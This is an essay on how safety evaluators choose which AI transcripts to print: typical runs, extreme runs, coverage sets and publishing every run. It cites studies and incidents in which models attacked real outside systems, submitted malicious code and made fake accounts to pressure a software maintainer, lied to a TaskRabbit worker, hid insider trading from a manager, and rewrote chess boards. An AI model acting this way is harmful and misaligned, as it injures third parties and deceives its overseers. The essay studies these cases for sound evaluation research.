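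There is also some evidence that typical examples make better material for later analysis. *RefCell* describes a method that separates two groups of cells by drawing a boundary between them. The angle of the boundary varied widely over 200 repeats with randomly selected cells, but much less with typical cells. However, a boundary based only on typical cells may be stable because the awkward cases are missing, so its stability doesn't show that it is accurate.

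### Pools with no real center

All of these rules work best when most runs fall near the middle of a single cluster, but many pools don't have that shape. In Larsen's study, 20 runs of one request for harmful instructions across the four temperatures produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full compliances. A rule that picks from the largest group would select a partial answer, although the model refused or fully complied in the other 11 runs.

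The central score can also be one that almost no runs have. Suppose ten runs have a severity score of 1, ten have a score of 9, and one has a score of 5. The median and mean are both 5, and the run that scored 5 also has the smallest average difference in score from the others. Choosing a transcript by any of these three rules would select the one run that is unlike all the rest.

Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, show the same thing with text. In one of their examples, a customer's router keeps dropping its connection, and the model is instructed to send either repair steps or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. Most of the replies do one or the other. Standard minimum Bayes risk picks a reply that does a bit of each, because that reply is fairly similar to all the others, even though it breaks the instruction.

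To measure how often the method goes wrong, they built 3,000 pools of replies, each divided into known groups of 25, such as sentences, paragraphs, lists or tables. They then checked whether the selected reply was also the most central one in its own group. It was in 36% of cases with BERTScore and 48% with BLEURT, two common similarity measures. Sorting the replies into clusters first and choosing only within the largest raised those figures to about 73% and 76%. They deliberately made the groups equal in size, so the failure rate in ordinary pools could be quite different.

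A medoid can come from a minority of the runs. Suppose four runs comply, with any two 0.8 apart, and three refuse in nearly identical words, with any two 0.1 apart. Each refusal is 0.9 from each compliance. A compliance then has an average distance of 0.85 from the other runs and a refusal 0.63, so the medoid is a refusal although most runs complied. Real refusals can be very uniform. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of the 91 greedy refusals by the model Qwen2.5 on one set of harmful prompts began with the same four words, "I'm sorry, but I". An evaluator who measures distance by wording is therefore likely to select refusals more often than their share of the runs warrants.

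### Rare harms, and one medoid per cluster

Rare behavior is a harder problem for this view than for random draws. A random draw from the example pool can select a severe run, but the median rule never will, and running the model 2,000 times instead of 20 wouldn't help if the rate stayed the same. A model that never misbehaves can have the same typical transcript as one that misbehaves in 40% of runs.

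Typical transcripts can mislead readers who are comparing versions of a model. If a developer cuts the rate of some harm from 60% to 40%, the median transcript switches from harmful to harmless, and the problem appears to be solved. If the developer then cuts the rate from 40% to zero, a larger improvement, the printed example may not change.

Defenders of typical transcripts can offer a good reply by sorting the runs into clusters and printing each cluster's medoid, its most central run, with the cluster's size. In the pool of six, the reader would see one refusal labeled "4 of 6 runs" and one compliance labeled "2 of 6". Biologists already do part of this. *Layer‐Specific Astrocyte Morphological Responses in the CA3 Hippocampus Region* sorts brain cells called astrocytes into clusters by shape and shows the most central cell from each.

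Under this reply, one transcript no longer stands for the pool, and the method is close to choosing a set for variety. But a fixed rule still picks the run that represents each cluster, and the cluster sizes keep readers from assuming that the clusters are equally common. An author with room for only one transcript can print the medoid of the largest cluster, labeled "typical of 4 of the 6 runs", so that readers know the other two were different.

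The selection then depends heavily on the clustering. The author has to decide how many clusters to allow and how to measure distance, and clustering too coarsely can merge a small harmful group into a large harmless one. A single severe run among 20 is especially easy to lose. It could form its own cluster, but removing outliers, which helped find a better center for the microscope images, would delete it.

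## The case for the most extreme transcript

A safety tester is often looking for the run that outlier removal would delete. One verified case is enough to show that a model can do a certain kind of harm, so for that purpose the run that scored 9 in the example pool matters more than the other 19 runs. An example meant to show only that a behavior can occur, not how often, is called an *existence proof*. The simplest way to provide one is to print the highest-scoring, or extreme, transcript.

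"This agent never deletes a customer's database" is a claim about every run, past and future, so no number of clean runs can prove it, but a single deletion disproves it. The deletion counts whether the tester came across it by chance or spent weeks trying to provoke it.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an analysis's burden of proof depends on its purpose, and that safety work may need only a few identified incidents, such as database deletions. Deletions are rare, so a person can check the flagged cases by hand and discard the false alarms. Missed cases are a bigger concern, so the evaluator should design the search to keep them few. By contrast, finding which behaviors correlate with success on a task requires a carefully calibrated classifier, and making a causal claim requires guarding against both false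 alarms and misses.

Misses are hard to avoid even in a large search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests, which found three cases of a Claude model getting into a real outside system without permission. The scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others that were similar or worse. "Nothing worse" is informative here because readers know how many transcripts were searched. Four in 481 million isn't a useful rate, though, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of the internet access that a break-in requires.

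In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone after real targets. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. Nine of the ten were among 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Printing the median of the 43 Mythos 5 runs would have shown no unsanctioned action, and choosing one at random would have picked the worst about 2% of the time.

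### How many runs it takes to find one case

If a behavior occurs at rate p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs include at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True rate | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A tester who makes n runs has about a 63% chance of seeing a 1-in-n behavior at least once, because the chance of missing it every time, (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, is close to 1/e, or about 0.37, for any large n. This holds for a 1-in-100 behavior in 100 runs and a 1-in-1,000 behavior in 1,000 runs. If two testers each find one of these behaviors and print one case without the number of runs, readers can't tell that the first behavior is ten times as common.

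The bottom row provides the best statistical argument for searching for extreme cases. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 runs will almost certainly not appear in 100 test runs, but it would appear about 100 times in a million uses of the model. A tester who relies on a representative sample will usually discover the behavior only after users have encountered it.

The number of runs also affects how bad the worst one looks. Suppose each run's severity is expressed as a quantile, the share of all the runs the model might produce that are less severe. If there are no ties, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worst of n runs falls below some quantile u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the worst run's position is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and its average is

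∫₀¹ u · nuⁿ⁻¹ du = n / (n + 1)

The worst of 20 runs sits on average at about the 95th percentile of severity, and the worst of 1,000 at the 99.9th. A developer who tests a model 1,000 times and publishes the worst transcript will therefore tend to look worse than one who does the same after testing an identical model 20 times. Comparing the worst transcripts of two models makes sense only if the testers ran both models the same number of times on the same prompts.

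Even then the comparison is noisy. The worst of 20 runs is below the 90th percentile 12% of the time and above the 99th percentile 18% of the time. In the example pool, one run in 20 scored 9, and the Wilson interval for the rate of such runs is about 1% to 24%.

Picking the highest score is a fixed rule, but it leaves more room for an author's preferences than picking the medoid does, because the author decides when to stop running the model. If the behavior occurs at any rate above zero, an author who keeps running the model will eventually get a case. Unless the report gives the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the case came on run 14 or run 14,000.

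### Forecasting from the worst few

An evaluator who keeps more than one extreme result, and knows how many tests they came from, can learn something about frequency from them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that would appear among tens of thousands of prompts from tests on a few hundred. They start from each prompt's *elicitation probability*, which is the rate of the behavior for that one prompt. If a model answers n prompts once each, with rates p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one case is

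1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate rate for every prompt. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a case, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

Much of the risk often sits with the few prompts that have the highest rates, so Jones and colleagues forecast how high those rates will go. Let Q(n) be the rate that only one prompt in n reaches. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maximums, they assume that far enough into the tail

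−ln Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the top rate by the same factor. The evaluator fits this relationship to the ten highest rates in the test. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a rate of 10⁻³ and the top prompt in 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻². The size of the exponent falls from 3 to 2, so each tenfold increase multiplies it by two thirds. It would be about 1.33 for 10,000 prompts and 0.89 for 100,000, giving top rates of about 4.6% and 13%. The evaluator could thus forecast a prompt that succeeds about one time in eight from a test in which no prompt succeeded more than about one time in 100.

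They tried this on requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a broader range of test sizes, it was that close in 72% of cases. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the transformed rates. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they falsely reassure developers.

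The forecast rests on only ten values, so it can change with the particular prompts tested. It also assumes that later prompts will resemble the tested ones, but people trying to misuse a model adapt. Still, the method uses the upper tail to infer something about the rest of the distribution, which can't be done from a single printed transcript. Jones and colleagues also warn that red teamers who optimize prompts to bring out a behavior can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

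### The ape-language parallel

Critics of scheming research have a less technical complaint about extreme transcripts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from AISI, compares scheming research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by Allen and Beatrix Gardner, learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence that she could combine signs into new meanings.

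"Water bird" was in effect an extreme transcript, a highlight from years of signing. Researchers wrote down the most impressive feats without asking how often an apt combination would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace began as an enthusiast, but he recorded and tallied every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

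Summerfield and colleagues treat a story from the GPT-4 system card as a modern equivalent. In the familiar version, the model tried to hire a worker on the odd-jobs marketplace TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. The New York Times included the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity. Retellings usually leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't browse the web. The prompts and the transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted at the lie.

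Reporting a rate would not have fixed this, because the missing information is about what happened in a single run. The episode may still show that GPT-4 could write a lie to a stranger when a task called for one, but it doesn't show that the model would come up with such a plan and carry it out alone, which is how many people have understood it. Verifying a case has to include working out which steps the model took and which the tester took.

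People who retell a result can also omit its caveats. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024) reported that a model in a simulated trading job used an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. They told readers that the result shows only that such behavior can happen, and to draw no conclusion about how likely it is. Summerfield and colleagues quote this kind of caution with approval but note that later papers and press reports can present the findings as firmer than they are.

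Summerfield and colleagues don't want researchers to stop printing examples, which they say help readers judge potential harms for themselves. They want researchers to also report how often the behavior occurred and clearly describe the circumstances. One of their cases shows why frequency matters. Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) reported that the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 often hack the game when set to play chess against a strong program. According to Summerfield and colleagues, o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek did in 8%, but a transcript of one attempt from each would have made the two models look equally bad.

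### Whether a worst case needs a rate

The obvious defense is that safety testers care about worst cases, so anecdotes are good enough. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a worst case, but they argue that nobody can judge the extent of the risk without knowing how likely the behavior is to recur. They give the example of a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. The player may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and one call isn't enough to tell which. Similarly, a single transcript might reflect a standing tendency to scheme, or random variation that the circumstances of that run happened to provoke.

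This objection works well against claims about motive but less well against claims about harm. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the data is gone whether or not the agent had a standing tendency to delete things. Even if deletions are random, a million uses will produce a fairly predictable number of them. But one transcript shows only that a deletion can happen, and predicting whether there will be one or ten thousand requires knowing the rate.

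Another reply from red teamers is that much of their work is trying to disprove claims such as "the model always follows its developer's rules", and one counterexample is enough to do that without a control group. They also want a system card to mention every known kind of violation that users might have to deal with, including rare ones. This seems right as long as the report claims only that the model *can* do something, not that it tends to. One good case per model would support the title of Meinke and colleagues' (2025) paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. But they also write in the abstract that the models "readily engage" in such behavior, which is a claim about frequency.

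Some people also argue for a lower bar of evidence because scheming could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the importance of an outcome shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence for it. That is correct, but a developer can still reasonably delay a release over a single unexplained transcript while admitting that one transcript is weak evidence of a general tendency.

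The two sides may disagree less than the tone of the critique suggests. Magda Dubois and Cozmin Ududec, who helped write *Lessons from a Chimp*, also co-wrote the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, as did Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote several of the papers that *Lessons from a Chimp* criticizes. In that joint paper, they accept that a few identified incidents may be enough for safety evaluation, and they ask for prevalence figures when the question is whether a test score reflects real ability or will carry over to real use.

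### Turning one run into a rate

An evaluator who has found a striking run can often rerun the scenario to measure how frequently the behavior recurs. The original run shouldn't count toward the new rate. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 scenarios once each, and the behavior occurs in 1% of runs of each scenario. About ten scenarios will show the behavior, each with an observed rate of 100%. A hundred fresh runs of each would bring the observed rate down to around 1%.

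In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run from the July incident. Long agent runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of its tool calls.

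They also varied the summary by adding between 0 and 16 clarifications, in steps of two, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They did 25 runs at each of the nine levels, for a total of 225 runs per model.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications, which puts the lower 95% confidence bound on the rate at about 89%. The attack in this run was therefore not a fluke of which tokens the model happened to sample after that point. With an added section that explicitly told it not to attack, the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a Wilson interval of 4% to 30%).

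Those figures are conditional on the model already being about to attack. They don't measure how often the challenge leads Mythos 5 to that point, and a 100% rate from there is compatible with a 2% rate from the start. The original runs are a better guide to what happens from the start. Nine of the 43 (21%, with an interval of 11% to 35%) involved some kind of unsanctioned action. "Continued" is also a broad category that covers preparation for an attack as well as attempts and completed harm.

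The replay was also not exact. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, and Järviniemi and colleagues replaced these with neutral wording in every version, including the one with no clarifications. This strengthens the result in one respect, because a reader might otherwise have blamed the misleading words for the attack.

The researchers used 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the problem went beyond one incident. Each scenario gave a model a hacking challenge and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

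| Model | Runs | Share that attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Six of the eight models would have an extreme transcript to show. Mythos 5.1's would be its only case in 300 runs, but it could look as alarming as any of the roughly 300 cases from Mythos 5.

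The rates also need careful interpretation. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its output included a statement that the tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real test. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have cut some attacks short. Suspicion of an alignment test appeared more often in the newer Claude models' runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the drop from Mythos 5 to those models comes from it. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in 500 runs. By the rule of three, that suggests a rate below about 0.6%, though the limit should be somewhat higher because each scenario was run five times. But GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles and seldom mentioned the harm or the limits of the task, so it might well attack where the obstacles are smaller.

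## The case for a set chosen to cover different kinds of run

An author with room for three transcripts can print a coverage set, with one run of each kind, instead of choosing between the usual run and the worst one. The argument for this is that a second example of the same kind adds little, while an example of another kind shows the reader something new.

Suppose the author sorts the 20 runs in the example pool into three kinds: 12 in which the behavior is absent (a score of 1), 5 in which it is mild (2 or 4) and 3 in which it is severe (7 or more). A coverage set of three transcripts always includes one of each kind. Three transcripts drawn at random would do so only 16% of the time, and 19% of the time the behavior would be absent from all three.

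Political scientists face the same problem when they can study only a few countries in depth. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) had a computer draw 500 random samples of five cases from a population whose values ran from 0 to 1. The sample means were right on average but had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of 1,000. A researcher gets only one sample of five, which could easily be unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring suggest that a set of diverse cases probably has a better claim to represent the population than any other small sample, including a typical case.

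### What each type of case can support

Patton's *Qualitative evaluation and research methods* (1990) uses the term *purposeful sampling* for picking the few cases that will teach a researcher most about their question. The right cases therefore depend on the question. Of the seven types of case that Seawright and Gerring describe, four matter most for transcripts.

| Type of case | How the researcher picks it | Example among runs | What it can support |
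|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Close to what a general pattern predicts | A score of 1 where most runs score 1 | Studying how the usual outcome comes about |
| Diverse | One from each category, or high, middle and low values | One absent, one mild, one severe | Showing the range of outcomes |
| Extreme | Far from the average on one measure | The run that scored 9 | An open-ended search for causes |
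| Deviant | Far from what a general pattern predicts | A very hard task solved in three steps | Finding a cause that the pattern leaves out |

Extreme and deviant cases are easy to confuse. In data on 1995, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were extreme because they had the lowest democracy scores of any country. Singapore was deviant because it was much less democratic than its wealth predicted. A run with a severity score of 4 is well below the top of the scale, but it is deviant if every other run of that scenario scored 1.

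A diverse set also shows what different kinds of run have in common. Patton argues that a pattern that holds across very different cases is likely to be central to what is being studied. Such a pattern can also rule out some explanations. If the model mentions being watched in the harmless, mild and severe transcripts alike, that remark can't by itself explain why one run turned severe.

None of these types supports a claim about frequency. Seawright and Gerring warn that taking one high case and one low case distorts the picture if high cases are more common. Dubois and colleagues advise using examples only to communicate findings and basing conclusions on statistics for the whole population. An author can address both points by labeling each of the three transcripts with the number of runs of its kind ("12 of 20 runs", "5 of 20" and "3 of 20").

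The author still has to choose a run within each kind. Seawright and Gerring recommend picking at random if the members of a category are very similar, and picking a typical member if they aren't. For the severe runs, which scored 7, 7 and 9, that favors a 7. Patton also notes that readers may dismiss a very extreme case as a freak, which is another reason to avoid the 9.

Some evidence suggests that diverse selection works. *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* compares nine methods in simulations. Diverse selection, simple random sampling and a method that picks the cases with the most influence on a statistical result generally did better than the others. But the simulations tested how well each method helps to estimate causes, which is also the main concern of Seawright and Gerring. The results are therefore only indirect evidence for an author who wants to describe what a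 model does.

### Looking where problems are likely

Evaluators use the same approach to decide which transcripts to read. Dubois and colleagues recommend a purposeful sample that covers score categories, borderline results, extreme scores, and tasks on which repeated attempts got very different scores. The sample also includes transcripts of different lengths, because behavior in long transcripts may differ substantially from behavior in short ones.

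Other advice is meant to catch faults in the test itself. Error messages and runs that nearly reach the message limit may point to broken tools or a badly designed task. If a model succeeds in suspiciously few steps, or solves hard tasks while failing easier ones, it may have found an unintended shortcut. These deviant cases are worth reading even if their scores look ordinary.

Dubois and colleagues give an example of why rare but critical categories need to be oversampled: a chatbot for which 5% of conversations are mental health crises. A random sample of 20 conversations would include one crisis on average, but 36% of such samples would include none.

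*EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, uses a detailed plan of this kind to check its automatic judges against human readers. It draws 240 of 1,440 outputs, 15 for each combination of four broad task classes and four difficulty levels. Each group of 15 includes at least two outputs from every score band that has any (exactly zero, up to 33, up to 67 and up to 100), and the remaining places are filled in proportion to the size of the bands. No task may supply more than two outputs. Outputs that scored zero are kept, even when the agent delivered no file, because a judge's mistake matters most for those outputs.

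Many judges, which Dubois and colleagues call scanners, flag only the transcripts in which they detect something. People naturally read those first and can find the false alarms among them. The cases the judge missed are all in the unflagged transcripts, so Dubois and colleagues tell evaluators to read a sample of those too. In the example pool, someone who opened only the three high-scoring runs might discover that the judge had overrated one of them, but not that it had underrated a run they hadn't opened.

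### Turning a coverage set back into a rate

Whoever builds a coverage set chooses how many severe runs to include, so the share of severe runs in the set isn't an estimate of how often they occur. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) started from 59,316 conversations between sales agents and customers, of which 319, or 0.5%, had ended in a verified conversion. The researchers took 25 conversations that converted and 35 that didn't. Conversions made up 42% of the sample, almost 80 times their share of all the conversations.

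Reweighting can undo this. Each transcript that a person reads counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection:

estimated rate = (1/N) Σ y_i / π_i

N is the number of runs in the pool, and the sum covers the transcripts the person read. For each transcript i, y_i is 1 if the person found the behavior and 0 if not, and π_i is the chance that the plan would select that transcript.

Suppose a person reads all three runs in the example pool that the judge scored 7 or more, plus three drawn at random from the other 17. The person agrees that two of the high-scoring runs are severe and finds one severe run among the others that the judge had missed. Three of the six transcripts, or 50%, are severe. But the high-scoring runs were certain to be read, so each counts once. Each of the others had a 3 in 17 chance and counts as 17/3, or about 5.7 runs. The estimate is therefore

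(2 + 17/3) / 20 ≈ 38%

The judge's own figure was 15%. The one missed case accounts for 28 of the estimate's 38 percentage points, because each low-scoring run that the person read represents itself and almost five others that nobody read. The estimate would have been 10% with no missed cases among the three low-scoring runs that the person read, and 67% with two.

Such an estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one reading. Suppose the judge had missed only one case in the pool, so that the true rate was 15%. The person would find that case 18% of the time and estimate 38%, and would otherwise estimate 10%. These estimates average 15% over many readings, but neither is close to it. Finding one missed case in three transcripts is compatible, at the 95% level, with 1 to 14 missed cases among the 17, and so with a true rate of 15% to 80%. Reading 12 of the 17 instead of 3 would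 help a lot, since each would then count as only 1.4 runs.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, ran into this problem with real transcripts. They built judges to detect four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents. To check the judges, they aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, then reweighted the results. The table shows how many of the human-confirmed flaws the GPT-5.4 judge caught.

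| Flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught, unweighted | Share caught, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is easy to guess | 18 | 1 | 95% | 93% |
| Model can see the answer | 52 | 10 | 84% | 70% |
| Tools are broken | 9 | 1 | 90% | 74% |
| Answer format is unclear | 14 | 6 | 70% | 25% |

The weighted estimate is that the judge misses three in four cases of unclear answer formats, although its unweighted figures look fairly good. Each missed case counted about seven times as much as a caught one, on average, because people had read a much smaller share of the unflagged transcripts. The estimate rests on only six missed cases, and the interval for the share caught runs from 13% to 51%. The graders could also see the judges' verdicts, which Dubois and colleagues advise against, so the judges may have done worse than these figures suggest.

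An evaluator can save some reading by reviewing a different share of each group. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how much this reduces the number of human reviews when an LLM judge predicts human scores better in one group than in another. The reduction is larger when most of the outputs belong to the group where the judge predicts best.

Reweighting requires a random draw within each group. A run that someone picked because it looked odd had an unknown chance of selection, so nobody can calculate its weight. In an earlier phase of the sales study, 60% of conversations with human agents converted and none of the ten with an AI agent did. The researchers had chosen those ten for high engagement, so reweighting could not correct the comparison. They attribute the gap to biased sampling as much as to performance.

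### Asking a language model for a diverse set

Reading enough transcripts to sort them is slow, so an author may want a language model to choose the set. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) did this with survey answers in *LLM or Human?*. They asked 69 people, most with machine-learning expertise, to assess research abstracts written by a person, a model or both. They then gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 V2 a subset of the written answers and asked for examples that "represent the diversity of perspectives".

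The prompt asked for exemplars that differed in reasoning, content, sentiment and style, and that represented common patterns in the data. The model had to explain what diversity each exemplar added. One researcher reviewed all the exemplars for accuracy, relevance and faithfulness to what participants thought. The model then used the exemplars as a guide when it labeled the full set of answers.

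These criteria can conflict. The prompt called for a balanced mix of positive, negative and neutral answers, but if 80% of answers are negative, a balanced set won't represent the common pattern. The prompt left the choice between balance and representativeness to the model. A human review like this one can catch an exemplar that misrepresents its source, but a reviewer who reads only the exemplars can't tell whether the model left out a whole kind of answer.

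The prompt also told the model to return its choices in JSON, a strict data format, and to "simplify or paraphrase" any answer containing characters that would break it. Agent transcripts are full of characters that can do this, such as quotation marks, line breaks and backslashes, so someone who reused the prompt to choose transcripts might print text that the tested model never wrote. It would be safer to ask only for the run numbers and have ordinary software copy the transcripts.

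### Deciding what counts as a kind

The main weakness of coverage sets is that somebody has to define the kinds, and their choice can determine which runs readers see. Seawright and Gerring acknowledge that researchers have to divide continuous measures into categories arbitrarily, so an author who wants a more alarming example can get one by moving a boundary. Suppose the categories in the example report were scores of 1–3, 4–7 and 8–10 instead. They would contain 15, 4 and 1 runs, and the run that scored 9 would be certain to be printed because it is the only one in its category. Under the original division, a random pick from the severe runs would include it a third of the time.

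Sorting by more features soon produces more kinds of run than a report has room to show. Three levels of severity, two of length and the presence or absence of a tool error make 12 combinations, even if the pool has just 20 runs. The author then has to decide which features matter, and may leave out the one a reader cares about.

Even with agreed definitions, judges can sort the same transcripts differently. Mohl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 identical instructions for spotting broken tools. Their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In one benchmark that deliberately makes agents set up their own software, GPT-5.4 often labeled the agents' difficulties as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated them as part of the test. People disagreed too, and when a model attacked a website using a secret key it seemed to remember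 from training, neither the judges nor the human grader could decide with confidence whether that counted as a flaw in the test.

As with draws and distance measures, the author can fix the categories before reading any transcripts, but that limits the set to kinds of run the author expected. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* describes a more flexible approach, in which researchers alternate between collecting and analyzing data until they reach saturation, the point where nothing new turns up. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving judges an "other" category, which can reveal behavior that nobody had thought to define. An author could combine these approaches by fixing the main categories in advance and reporting which ones were added later.

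When runs are drawn at random, the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough guide to when to stop looking for new kinds. It divides the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of runs, which approximates the chance that the next run will be of a kind not yet seen. If every distinct score in the example pool is its own kind, only the 9 has appeared once, so the chance is about 1 in 20. If the kinds are instead absent, mild and severe, each has appeared at least three times, so the estimate is zero.

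## The case for publishing every run

Every selection rule leaves something out. A coverage set, for example, can include only the kinds of run that someone thought to look for. The argument for publishing every run is that authors can't foresee what readers will ask, so they should release all the runs and let readers select from them.

With all 20 transcripts from the example pool, a reader could make any of the selections described so far, such as drawing three runs at random, finding a medoid under another distance, or reading the run that scored 9. They could also recompute the rate with a different judge. A reader who has only a selection can't recover the other runs. Running the tests again is a poor substitute, because long agent runs are expensive and the model or its tools may have changed since.

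### What a rollout card holds

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) propose a standard bundle for publishing agent runs, which they call rollouts. The core of the bundle is a record of the task, the state of the environment, the messages and tool calls with their results, any files the agent produced, and the timing. A crash appears there as a change of status, so failed runs are recorded too.

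The card also records how each published number was produced. A *view* is the set of fields an analysis read, and a *reporting rule* is the procedure that turned those fields into a score, including how it treated crashes. A *drops manifest* lists what the analysis omitted, such as runs it filtered out and fields it never read.

For the example pool, the view would be the judge's severity scores, and the reporting rule would be the share of runs scoring 7 or more. The manifest would show that the analysis left out tool errors and timing, so a reader interested in either would know to go back to the record. Masters and colleagues designed the card for scores, but an author could use the same format to state how they chose a printed transcript.

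Some papers already state in their text how many results they removed and why. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether agents that refuse a harmful request in words also refrain from acting on it. They collected 18,144 rows of results, removed 648 duplicates and excluded 76 errors, which left 17,420 for analysis.

### Runs that disappear before the score

The software that produces scores rarely includes such accounting. Masters and colleagues read the code in 50 popular repositories for testing and training models, and checked what happened when a run crashed, timed out or got an unreadable verdict from a judge. None showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the headline score.

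| How the code treats failures | Entries |
|---|---|
| Absorbs them into the headline score, which can change it | 11 |
| Drops them with no visible count | 31 |
| Logs them somewhere, but not beside the score | 9 |

The entries add up to 51 because one repository treats failures differently in two of its tests.

Tools differ in how they handle failures. FastChat, which runs a chatbot test called MT-Bench, assigns a rating of −1 when a judge's reply lacks a score in the expected format, then removes those ratings before averaging. SWE-agent, which repairs software, deletes some crashed or over-budget runs from its submission file. A training library called verifiers turns errors in its scoring code into rewards of zero, so a broken grader looks like a bad answer.

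Suppose the evaluator in the running example had launched 25 runs and five had crashed. The reported rate would be 3 out of 20, or 15%. The rate for all 25 would be 12% if none of the crashed runs would have been severe, and 32% if all five would have been. A reader who doesn't know about the crashes can't work out this range, and no selection rule can pick a transcript that the software discarded.

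Dropped runs can also distort comparisons. SWE-agent and Agentless, two systems built on the same version of GPT-4o, submitted results for 500 software-repair tasks. SWE-agent had no patch for 50 tasks, and Agentless had none for 4. The gap between their scores is 15.6 percentage points if missing patches count as failures and 13.3 points if they are excluded.

Masters and colleagues chose the repositories in their audit to cover several categories, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is across all agent research. Reading the code also shows only that failures can be left out of results, not how many were left out of any published result. But other evidence also suggests that disclosure is incomplete. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) reports an average disclosure score of 0.38 out of 1 for agent benchmarks, compared with 0.66 for older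 kinds, and none of the twelve papers fully specified the software that ran its tests.

### Grading the same runs again

Preserved runs let later researchers change the grading and leave everything else fixed. Masters and colleagues did this with public outputs from several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What they varied | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | How software runs or extracts the answer | 0.6 points |
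| GPQA (science questions) | How software runs or extracts the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a model as judge | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Checking the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

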